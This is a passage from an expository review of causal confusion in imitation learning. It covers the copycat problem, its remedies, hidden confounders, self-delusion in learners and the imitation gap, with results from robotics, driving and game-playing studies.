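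Other methods need less help, but none works from existing recordings alone. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs no rewards or expert queries, but it requires choosing the state in which each demonstration starts, which can't be done for video that already exists. The method masks a feature unless some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to what the expert then does.

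*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests Cupid, a method that identifies the demonstrations responsible for a robot's failures and rebalances the training data. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background accompanied the horizontal pull. The robot learned to rely on the background, knocked down the stacked books and succeeded only 44% of the time. Cupid raised success to 84%. Another method, Demo-SCORE, compared failed states with successful ones and identified the stacked book as the cause, but the book was only present during the failures and did not cause them.

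### Recording what the person noticed

Some researchers have collected evidence of what the demonstrator was attending to. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. Their method adds a term to the cloning loss that penalises the policy's image network when its activity is concentrated in parts of the frame the person did not look at. The eye tracker is needed only during recording.

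On average, the method scored 27.1% above plain cloning on Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, and 13.0% above it on the unaltered games. In the driving simulator, the gains were 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. In the game Qbert, drawing the previous action on the screen cut the plain cloner's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and adding gaze recovered only part of the loss, raising the score to 5,840.

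The theory behind the method assumes that irrelevant things don't affect where people look, but a driver may well glance at the dashboard. Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that the assumption is not always true, and say they did not design the method for the copycat problem.

In Dai and colleagues' method, the teacher points out which objects matter by sticking small printed markers on them before a demonstration and saying things like "pick up the cup" during it. Software then blanks out everything in the picture that the teacher didn't mark or mention. The robot learns from these filtered pictures, and a second network learns to extract the same features from unfiltered pictures, so the finished robot doesn't need markers or speech.

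Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each person gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. With seven minutes of pooled data for each method, the robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with markers and speech and about 40% without them. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, which probably helped them choose useful markers.

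A learner that has only existing recordings can't use DAgger, try out candidate graphs, change how a demonstration starts or put an eye tracker on the demonstrator. It can still use a larger model and more varied footage. A presenter's narration or the head movements of someone wearing a camera may partly substitute for gaze and markers, though neither is as precise. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that even a short instruction can help. None of their policies pressed all three red buttons needed to open a door in the game Quake, perhaps because skipping a button looks so much like ordinary play. Adding the instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially.

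As of November 2026 there is no general cure. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review the known cases and conclude that each has needed its own fix, none of which has been shown to transfer to another case. The exception they note is asking the expert, which is general but laborious. They mention Spencer and colleagues' objection but call the problem a "standing hazard" whatever its name. Larger pretrained robot models have it too. *What Matters, When?* (2026) reports that irrelevant visual content still affects policies built on pretrained vision-language models.

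Guo and colleagues describe another case, in which an operator takes over whenever a robot is about to fail and a small module learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the robot's intended action. If the module also receives the intended action as an input, it can cancel that action out, and it then has to learn the operator's whole action. Withholding the input solves the problem. With two hours of human data, their method raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. As they stress, no amount of data would remove the shortcut, but with enough data the module could learn the operator's whole action and the shortcut would be harmless, so this case arguably fits Spencer and colleagues' account as well.

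### The same confusion in learned rewards

A learner might try to avoid all this by inferring what people want instead of copying what they do. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem there. They trained reward functions on comparisons, each of which records which of two attempts at a task is better. The reward function is fitted so that

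P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards it gives the two attempts. The comparisons came from a known true reward and not from people, so Tien and colleagues could check the result. They used 52,326 comparisons and gave the reward function all the information it needed, then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

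| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the reward function could score these attempts accurately using signed distance instead of absolute distance. Signed distance is 10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 ten centimetres beyond it, whereas absolute distance rises again once the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The learned reward gave this behaviour 277 points, compared with 124 for successful feeding.

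In the reaching task, the true reward did not depend on the robot's joint angles or their speeds. Removing these and other irrelevant inputs drastically improved the robot's performance. The more irrelevant inputs Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the robot performed.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this to a well-known failure in the game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. A wrong cue may do more damage in a reward function than in a cloned policy, because reinforcement learning searches for situations where the reward is high, including those where it is high by mistake.

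### What accurate pseudo-labels leave out

Video pretraining has this problem even when the labelling model makes no mistakes. A pseudo-label records that the player pressed a key in a frame, but not which part of the frame the player was responding to. Morin and colleagues' bound, under which a policy cloned from perfect labels matches the demonstrators' policy, doesn't rule this out. The bound is an average over the situations the demonstrators got into, and the car that followed the brake light also did well in those.

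In Minecraft, the cracks that spread across a log are a cue something like the brake light. They appear during the 60 or so attack actions needed to break the log. The rule "keep attacking if there are cracks" would predict nearly all of those actions, but a policy that followed only this rule would never strike the first blow. OpenAI's Minecraft player learned to chop down trees, so it can't have relied on the cracks alone. The controller overlays that *NitroGen* reads are a more obvious example, because they show the player's buttons on the screen. Anyone who trains a policy on such videos has to cover the overlay first, or the policy's input will include those buttons, much as the input to de Haan and colleagues' clones included the previous action.

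Other differences between recordings and live play are too subtle for people to see. Yue and colleagues found that their policies did well on recorded data but played badly. They traced part of the gap to video compression and to two resizing programs whose outputs looked identical. Using the same resizing program for recordings and live play and varying the training images reduced the gap.

Varied footage should help with accidental cues, such as a bowl beside the cup, because not everyone keeps one there. It helps less with cues that the action itself produces, because those appear in everyone's videos. Only the few frames where an action starts or stops can then distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, so label timing matters most in those frames. Suppose a labelling model times each press of the brake by the light it produces, and so labels it one frame late. Its labels are still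 right in 198 of 200 frames, but "brake when the light is on" now fits all 200, while the correct rule appears to be wrong in two. A labelling model trained on real key presses can learn to allow for such delays. Latent action models have no real presses to correct them, so they are especially prone to this mistake.

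## Why do imitators repeat the previous action?

Imitators repeat the previous action because people usually do, so a policy that copies the previous action scores very well on recordings. Suppose a 100-step recording shows a driver braking at a red light until it turns green, then pressing the throttle for the rest of the recording. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at 98 of the 99 transitions between steps. But when the policy drives the car, it repeats its own last action. The car starts with the brake on, so the policy keeps braking and the car never moves.

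Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this form of causal confusion the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions correlate strongly over time and the policy can easily infer past actions from its observations.

Training can favour copying even over a policy that drives well. Suppose another policy watches the light but misjudges 3% of frames at random. It gets about 96 of the 99 transitions right and will get the car across the junction, but its training error is three times that of the copying policy. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned this into a rule of thumb. Cloning prefers to copy when

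error of the best-driving policy > ε

where ε is the fraction of frames in which past actions are a bad guide to the next one. Here ε is 1/99. The rule isn't rigorous, since some third policy might drive well and also have a lower error than copying.

The rare frames where the action changes also matter for learning about the driver. The single change here shows what the driver was waiting for, while the other 98 transitions show only that the driver carried on.

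### Past frames reveal past actions

A policy that sees past frames can copy the previous action even if action labels are removed from its input, because it can infer the action from how the frames change. For example, if a traffic light is the same size in two consecutive frames, the driver was braking, and if it looks larger in the second, the car was moving. An inverse dynamics model makes the same inference, so video that is easy to pseudo-label is also easy to copy from.

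A policy that sees only the current frame avoids copying the previous action, but it can't tell how fast anything is moving. Wen and colleagues tested policies with and without the previous frame on six simulated robots whose observations included joint positions but not speeds. Adding the previous frame raised the reward on five of the six. The policies with two frames still earned much less reward than the demonstrator on most of the robots, so copying can reduce a policy's performance even when past frames help overall.

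An imitator that sees only a single frame can make a similar mistake if it is also given the car's speed. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes policies trained on one camera image and the current speed, using recordings of an automated driver in a simulator. A stationary car in these recordings nearly always stays stationary in the next moment, so the policies learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the paper calls the inertia problem.

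The share of test drives that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best results came from 10 hours of recordings rather than 50 or 100. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because extra hours mostly add more ordinary driving. That may not be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on smaller and larger datasets from the same source, and the larger datasets sometimes gave slightly worse results, for reasons they don't yet know.

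Codevilla and colleagues addressed the problem by making the network predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual signs such as a clear road or a green light. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to start.

OpenAI's early Minecraft policies, which stood idle far too often, may have had a similar problem, since one idle frame usually follows another.

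### Measuring the copying

Demonstrators repeat actions too, so a test for copying has to show that the clone repeats actions more than the demonstrator does. Wen and colleagues collected actions from demonstrators, which were trained programs, and from their clones. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, without observations. A lower error means the actions are easier to predict from past actions alone.

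| Simulated robot | Error, demonstrator (×0.01) | Error, clone (×0.01) | Ratio of errors | Clone's reward as share of demonstrator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 69.3 | 1.8 | 38.5 | 11% |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.11 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Walker2d | 2.47 | 0.46 | 5.4 | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 9.81 | 2.97 | 3.3 | 61% |

The clone's actions were easier to predict on all six robots, and on these four the reward falls as the ratio rises. One Walker2d clone kept its right knee extended until it fell over, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving. Copying may not have caused all of the lost reward, because a robot that gets stuck for some other reason will also produce very predictable actions.

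The ratio in the table is called the action predictability ratio:

demonstrator's prediction error / clone's prediction error

Researchers compute the ratio that compares a clone's predictability with its demonstrator's in different ways. Wen and colleagues take its logarithm, so 0 means the two are equally predictable. With natural logarithms, Walker2d's 5.4 becomes about 1.7. Others use the plain ratio, where 1 means they are equally predictable, and predict from one past action instead of nine. The 2021 keyframe paper reports only the errors. These differences make results hard to compare across papers, though they all show whether a clone is more predictable than its demonstrator.

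### Remedies that work on recordings

Unlike DAgger, three remedies for copying work on existing recordings, provided they have action labels.

Wen and colleagues' first remedy trains three networks. An encoder compresses the frames into a summary e, a second network predicts the next action from e, and a third, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from e. Training penalises the encoder when the adversary succeeds.

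Removing everything about the previous action would go too far. In the traffic-light recording the previous action and the next one agree 98 times out of 99, so the encoder would have to discard nearly everything about the next action as well. Wen and colleagues therefore show the adversary the true next action. The adversary can get any shared information from there, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it and removes only the surplus. In symbols, the encoder tries to maximise

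H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the summary and the next action are known.

Together with a general penalty on the amount of information in e, this raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d. The demonstrator earned 1,780 on Hopper. When the adversary did not see the next action, the reward on Hopper was only 322. An imitator trained with the adversary but without the general penalty had more than ten times the plain clone's error on held-out Hopper recordings, yet earned more than twice the plain clone's reward. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when they used images instead of joint positions.

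Their 2021 method, keyframe weighting, is simpler and works with images. It first trains a small network to predict actions from past actions alone. Where this network predicts badly, the demonstrator was probably responding to something that happened, so the method gives that frame more weight in the cloning loss. If the frame where the light turns green counts 50 times as much as each other frame, the copying policy's error rises from 1% to 34%, while the policy that misjudges 3% of frames at random still has an expected error of 3%.

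In dense simulated traffic, a policy with past frames completed 33.0% of its drives with ordinary cloning and 43.4% with keyframe weighting. The latter was about the same as the 42.7% completed by a policy with only the current frame and the car's speed. Past frames mattered more without a speed reading. The single-frame policy then completed only 9.2% of its drives, compared with 25.7% for ordinary cloning with past frames and 36.8% for keyframe weighting. Very large keyframe weights can make the policy fit ordinary frames poorly and drift out of its lane.

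The third remedy, from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), splits the network into two streams. The memory stream takes the past frames as input and is trained to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, instead of the action itself. The policy stream predicts the action from the current frame and the memory stream's features. A block between the streams keeps the policy's training from turning the memory back into a record of past actions. While the car waits at the light, the change is zero, and information that the driver is braking doesn't help predict it, so the memory stream learns to detect cues that the action should change.

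In dense traffic without a speed reading, cars using this method completed 52.0 drives on average, compared with 34.1 for ordinary cloning, 41.9 for keyframe weighting and 31.2 for the adversary. But when Chuang and colleagues trained the memory stream to predict the previous action, which ought to encourage copying, the cars still averaged 47.0. Much of the gain may therefore come from separating the streams.

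Their most direct test of copying took scenes where the policy had chosen to keep driving and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the moving car appeared to be standing still. Ordinary cloning then stopped the car in 40.9% of cases, keyframe weighting in 23.0% and their own method in 16.2%. The road ahead had not changed, so all three policies relied partly on signs of what the car had just been doing.

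These experiments used true action labels, and guessed labels would make the last two remedies less reliable. Wen and colleagues warn that keyframe weighting can give high weight to wrong labels, because a wrong label also looks like a sudden change. If a labelling model marks one frame as "throttle" in the middle of the wait at the red light, the labels change three times instead of once, with two of the changes false. Residual prediction would train on the same false changes.

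### Policies that copy too little

Most of these experiments used regression policies, which output a single best estimate of the next action. Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and gradually refine it into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. A diffusion policy can represent several ways of doing a task instead of averaging them.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured the action predictability ratio for regression and diffusion policies on three simulated tasks, with 16 steps of history. The regression policies had ratios above 1, as expected from the copycat problem. The diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, meaning their actions depended less on past actions than the demonstrators' did.

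Switching plans partway through a movement can be just as harmful as copying the previous action. Someone who has started to go round an obstacle on the left should keep going left. A diffusion policy begins each chunk of actions from new noise, so it may switch sides halfway, which is one plausible reason for the low ratios. A low ratio could also come from a robot that is already in trouble and moving erratically.

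The remedy is nearly the opposite of the adversary. In past-token prediction, the policy has to output the actions it has already taken along with the ones to come:

(âₜ₋ₖ, …, âₜ₊ₕ) = π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ)

where k is the number of past steps and h the number of future ones. To get the past actions right, the network has to keep information about them. The robot can also use this as a check while it works. It generates several candidate sequences and picks the one whose past part best matches what it really did. Choosing among five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three hard simulated tasks.

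With past-token prediction, the policies' ratios came close to the demonstrators'. On two simulated tasks that require memory, the success rate rose from below 30% to nearly 100%. On four real-world tasks, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing one mug with another, the success rate averaged 70%. Policies without history averaged 15%, and those with history but without past-token prediction hardly ever succeeded on three of the four tasks.

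Torne and colleagues first used short histories to train the part of the network that processes images, then froze that part and stored its outputs. They considered this a way to save computing time, but later researchers disagree about whether it also affected the results.

### Longer histories

Researchers now give robots dozens of past frames, which can cause problems besides copying. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the main one is that the training data covers too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a robot that fumbles a few times soon has a history unlike any it was trained on.

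One of their experiments shows how hard this is to fix with a better training target. A simulated robot had to enter a password, and an extra loss forced its network to track how many buttons it had pressed. This improved the count on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the robot's success rate from 56% to 19%.

Their remedy is to shorten the history. About once a second, a vision-language model checks whether something important has just happened, such as a drawer opening. The policy sees only the current frame and the frames where such events began, which serve as the robot's memory. These frames are called keyframes, a term Wen and colleagues use differently, for training examples given extra weight.

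| Real task | Current frame only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Past-token prediction failed on the drawers because the robot pulls away the same way whether it has found a drawer empty or failed to grasp something, so remembering the movement doesn't reveal which happened. Plain history did badly on the mug task but caught up with the keyframe method once it had enough demonstrations.

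Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about plain history. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that more demonstrations and a better network design removed much of the harm from long histories. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the centre and then back to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations, policies given a long history did worse than those given a short one, but with 48 they did better. Even with 24, the policies that managed the pushing usually returned the block to the correct side, so poor control was a bigger problem than poor memory.

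When demonstrations are scarce, Agarwal and colleagues recommend training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories. Training this way made long-history policies about as successful as the best short-history ones.

They also question how much of Torne and colleagues' success came from past-token prediction. Their own plain policies already predicted past actions but did not always succeed, and freezing the image network helped on most of the tasks they compared. Sobol Mark and colleagues, however, found that freezing it substantially hurt performance. The two groups used different tasks and network designs, and nobody has settled the question.

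Researchers agree more that predicting actions in chunks helps. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that policies with history did much better when they predicted 50 actions at a time instead of 10, even if the robot carried out only the first 10 before predicting again. If the gripper is about to close on a cup, a policy that repeats the last action will get most of a long chunk wrong. Chunks help less with unpredictable events, such as the moment a light turns green. Park and Levine found that policies choosing one action at a time failed almost completely on two simulated tasks, even with unlimited new demonstrations, while policies with 25-action chunks worked. The one-action policies received only the current state, so they may not have failed because of copying previous actions.

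In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that longer histories lowered both the error on held-out recordings and the success rate. Copying the previous action would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of distribution shift. They point out that nobody has yet shown rigorously to what extent causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

Copying is easier to identify in a drone experiment from *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026). Lee trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames of an automated expert flying through simulated forests. The policy's typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Replacing the record of its last command with one from another frame changed its output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the destination in the same way changed it by only 0.01. When Lee removed the record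 of the last command, the policy relied on the drone's measured speed instead.

DAgger raised success to 21.1%, but further rounds brought no improvement and the policies still copied. Keyframe weighting and randomly hiding parts of the input during training did not stop the copying either. The drone's policy produced chunks of actions using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, so neither chunks nor this kind of policy reliably prevents copying. The expert's commands changed so slowly that repeating the last one was nearly always within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's next command.

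## What if the person knew something the video does not show?

Lee's drone had the information it needed but didn't use it. Sometimes the information a person acted on isn't in the recording, and then choosing different visible cues won't fix the problem. For example, a silent video won't show that a Minecraft player walked past a cave because she plans to come back with torches, that a man fetched a second cup because someone in the next room asked for tea, or that a cook put a pan down because the handle felt too hot.

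Robots have this problem when the person controlling them sees more than the robot's cameras record. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) tested a two-armed robot that had to reach for a block with the correct arm. The operators could see the block, but the cameras did not record it. The trained policy chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance.

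### Two doors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right of two doors. The demonstrator knows where it is. In 100 recordings she opens each door 50 times and always finds the prize, but nothing on the video shows how she knew. If the learner opens the left door with probability p, its average cloning loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = ½. The learner therefore picks a door at random and finds the prize half the time, and a million more recordings would not change that.

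It can make another mistake once it has chosen. In every recording where the demonstrator opened the left door, the prize was behind it, so

P(prize on the left | left door opened) = 1

A sequence model, which predicts each event from everything before it, will learn that the prize is behind whichever door the demonstrator picks. This rule is true of the demonstrator. But if the model picks the left door at random and applies the same rule to its own choice, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works through a version with two boxes, one of which contains a frog, and calls the mistake a self-delusion.

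Their remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, written with the same "do" as in the brake-light example. The prize's position caused the demonstrator's choice, so her choice reveals the position. It did not cause the learner's choice, so P(prize on the left | do(open left)) is still ½. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the learner's action and o what it sees afterwards. The wrong and right ways to update are

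P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The learner should leave out P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would have taken action a if θ were true. It can still learn from the results of its actions.

With two doors, opening one settles the matter. The delusion does more harm when the learner acts repeatedly and gets unreliable feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the learner tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best one, which should count against it. But the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, and a learner that counts its own choice as evidence multiplies the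 two:

6 × ⅓ = 2

The loss has doubled the odds of machine 3 against each of the others. The learner's belief that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

In one simulated run of 20 plays, a learner that made this mistake chose machine 3 on 19 of them and won five times. In another run it settled on a different wrong machine, and in a third it found the best one. When the learner treated its actions as interventions, it was playing the best machine nearly every time by the end of all three runs.

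This resembles the copycat problem, but better training on the same recordings won't fix it. A larger model with more data will estimate P(a | θ) more accurately and then misapply it just as badly. Ortega and colleagues' training method is similar to DAgger and needs an expert who knows θ, so it can't be used on archived video either. If the learner opens the right door where the recorded person opened the left, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that begins with the right door doesn't help, because in that one the prize was on the right. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem and think it requires assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

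*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a more optimistic view of combining the two. A model can learn the rules of a game from recordings, which takes most of the data. Further online training can then remove the delusion with little additional data.

Agents built on language models also seem to be misled by their own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reviews failed attempts on three benchmarks for cases such as an agent misjudging its progress because of something it had written before. It estimates that such cases made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), though deciding which steps count as wrong is partly subjective. These figures don't measure self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense, because an agent can also trust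 its own mistake when no fact is hidden from it.

### When copying still works

A hidden cause doesn't always do harm. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for when it does. Their example is a policy for driving on highways, learned from video filmed by drones overhead. The drones record where the cars are and how fast they move, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. The test depends on whether the light affects the outcome as well as the driver:

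- Imitation fails: acceleration ← tail light → safety
- Imitation works: acceleration ← tail light (no arrow to safety)

In both graphs, acceleration itself affects safety, and so do the positions and speeds that the drone can see.

In the failing graph, the light gives the driver information about when to brake that positions and speeds don't. In a simple numerical version, the driver always succeeds, while a clone that accelerates exactly as often as the driver in each visible situation succeeds half the time, because it accelerates at the wrong moments.

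The passing graph would fit a faulty light that flickers at random. The driver would still react to it, and the clone still couldn't tell when. But the flicker is unrelated to what is safe, so a clone that accelerates as often as the driver did at each distance and speed would do equally well on average.

The general rule is to remove the action's effects from the graph and check what still connects the action to the outcome. If some set of variables the learner can see accounts for every remaining connection, cloning the demonstrator's actions from those variables will match the demonstrator's average result. If no such set exists, the graph alone can't guarantee success, though it is sometimes still possible with the particular data. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the rule to tasks with several decisions.

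The two doors fail this test because the prize's position determines both the choice and the result. The test is harder to apply to real video because somebody has to draw the graph, including the hidden causes. Even when a case passes, the clone may not learn what the person was reacting to. In the faulty-light case, the clone drives as safely as the person did, but it has not learned that she reacts to tail lights.

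### Facts that come out over time

A tail light can change at any moment, but many hidden facts, such as which slot machine is best, stay the same for a whole episode. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that in these cases a learner can catch up with the demonstrator if its experience eventually reveals the fact and it can recover from its early mistakes. It also has to interact with the demonstrator or the environment during training.

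In experiments with five machines, learners that treated their past actions as the expert's sometimes matched the expert and sometimes stuck with their first choice forever. The stuck learners were right one time in five, even after 2,000 plays. A small change in how reliable the feedback was, or in how often the expert made mistakes, could change which outcome a learner reached. Learners that treated their actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

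The slot-machine arithmetic may explain why the change is so abrupt. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would multiply the odds by 6 × 1/19, or about a third, instead of doubling them, and the learner would give up on a bad machine. Somewhere between the two cases, the false evidence from the learner's own choices starts to outweigh the true evidence from the results.

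Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator knew. In one task, the learner was told whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving a behavioural cloner its last five steps should have helped it find the target, but it ran worse. DAgger showed no such sharp decline with the same history, and it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with the history than without it.

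They argue that interaction is necessary as well as sufficient, and they doubt that remedies for copying based only on recordings, such as keyframe weighting, can offer strong guarantees. This is a problem for learning from archived video, where the recordings may contain enough clues to identify the hidden fact but cloning can teach the learner to misread them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers a wider class of problems, including those with hidden facts that change during an episode.

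### Demonstrators who never need to look

Even a learner that could find out the missing fact may not know how, because a demonstrator who already knows it has no reason to search. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They prove that a perfect cloner ends up with

π(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o]

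so for each observation o it averages the teacher's behaviour over all the situations s that look like o.

The average can be a terrible policy. In one of their tasks there are four doors. The first needs a ten-digit code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows the order and always opens the 2-point door. A cloner picks one of the three at random, for an average of −0.67. Using the code would earn it 1 point, but the teacher never does that, so the cloner doesn't either.

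In other tasks, the learner is in a dark room with a light switch and has to cross a grid without stepping into lava or, in an easier version, without bumping into walls. The teacher is a program that has the map, so it walks the shortest path without needing the light and never touches the switch. Its demonstrations pair black frames with perfect moves.

| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Imitation and reward | ADVISOR |
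|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | 0.00 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| Lava, lit | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava, dark with switch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Walls, lit | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Walls, dark with switch | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Each score is the expected result from the best of ten random settings for that type of method, which may be why imitation does slightly better than −0.67 on the doors. ADVISOR, Weihs and colleagues' own method, imitates the teacher where the learner can predict the teacher's action from its own observations, and learns from reward elsewhere. It works well, but it needs a reward and a chance to practise.

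Anyone recording new demonstrations can take a simpler approach and make the demonstrator search. When the Maniformer team's operators included searching for the block in their demonstrations, the robot chose the correct arm 100% of the time, up from 50%. In *Vision in Action* (2025), the operator sees only what the robot sees and has to move the robot's camera to look around, so the recording includes those camera movements.

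Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, went further and hid information from the demonstrators that the learner could see. People steered a robot arm to fit pegs into matching holes while software masked the shape of the hole on their screens, so they had to feel their way in. The robot trained on the unmasked images. After demonstrations with a square and a star, it inserted two new shapes in 100% and 96% of attempts, compared with 20% and 17% after ordinary demonstrations. Blurring the whole image with moderate noise also helped, but heavy noise made the demonstrators fail too often to be useful. The result shows how much a learner can gain from watching people find things out, but it doesn't itself solve the imitation gap, because this robot had more information than its demonstrators.

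Ordinary video already contains some examples of people searching. The man who opened the wrong cupboard before finding his tea showed how to look for it, which someone who knew the kitchen would not have shown. An editor who cuts the search to make the demonstration cleaner removes the part a newcomer most needs.

Language models show a similar gap when they learn from a copy of themselves that has seen the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model 100 hard maths problems with and without the full solutions. It used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about nine times per answer with the solutions and 183 times without them. They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, and another on 800 written without it. The score on AIME24, a set of competition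 problems, fell from 54.8 to 20.2 for the first copy and to 51.0 for the second. The first copy had learned to write as if it already knew the solution. The answers it trained on were also about a sixth as long as the others, so they contained less working of any kind to learn from.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that the same extra information can hurt models that reason at length but help models trained mainly to follow instructions.

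### Missing requests and plans

Experiments with robot policies suggest that leaving a person's request out of a recording matters more when the scene allows more tasks. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy on robot demonstrations with the instructions removed. It succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that had the instructions. The scenes in training and testing were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task.

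*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a test in which π0.5, a robot policy trained with instructions, received blank ones. Its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks with clear visual cues, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene could call for several different actions. A real kitchen is closer to the second case, since a person standing at a counter with a knife and an onion could be about to do several things.

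A plan is harder to recover than a request, because people rarely announce their plans the way some of OpenAI's Minecraft players did. For *Game-TARS* (2025), ByteDance paid people to think aloud at least three times a minute while they played, because it considered reconstructing their thoughts afterwards nearly impossible. The trained agent succeeded on 63% of Minecraft tasks when it reasoned at selected moments, 55% when it never reasoned and 45% when it reasoned at every step. This comparison shows that reasoning at selected moments helped, but not whether the players' real thoughts taught the agent more than invented ones would have.

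*Player-1* (2026) uses a cheaper method, in which a vision-language model invents the player's reasons. The model first guesses the player's goal from up to 12 frames of a recording and the full list of her actions. It then writes a reason for each action without seeing later frames. This keeps the reasons from referring to things the player couldn't yet have seen, but they still rely on a goal guessed in hindsight. If the player walked past the cave intending to return with torches and the recording ended before she did, the model would have to give some other reason for her walking past.

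## What carries over when the learner has a different body?

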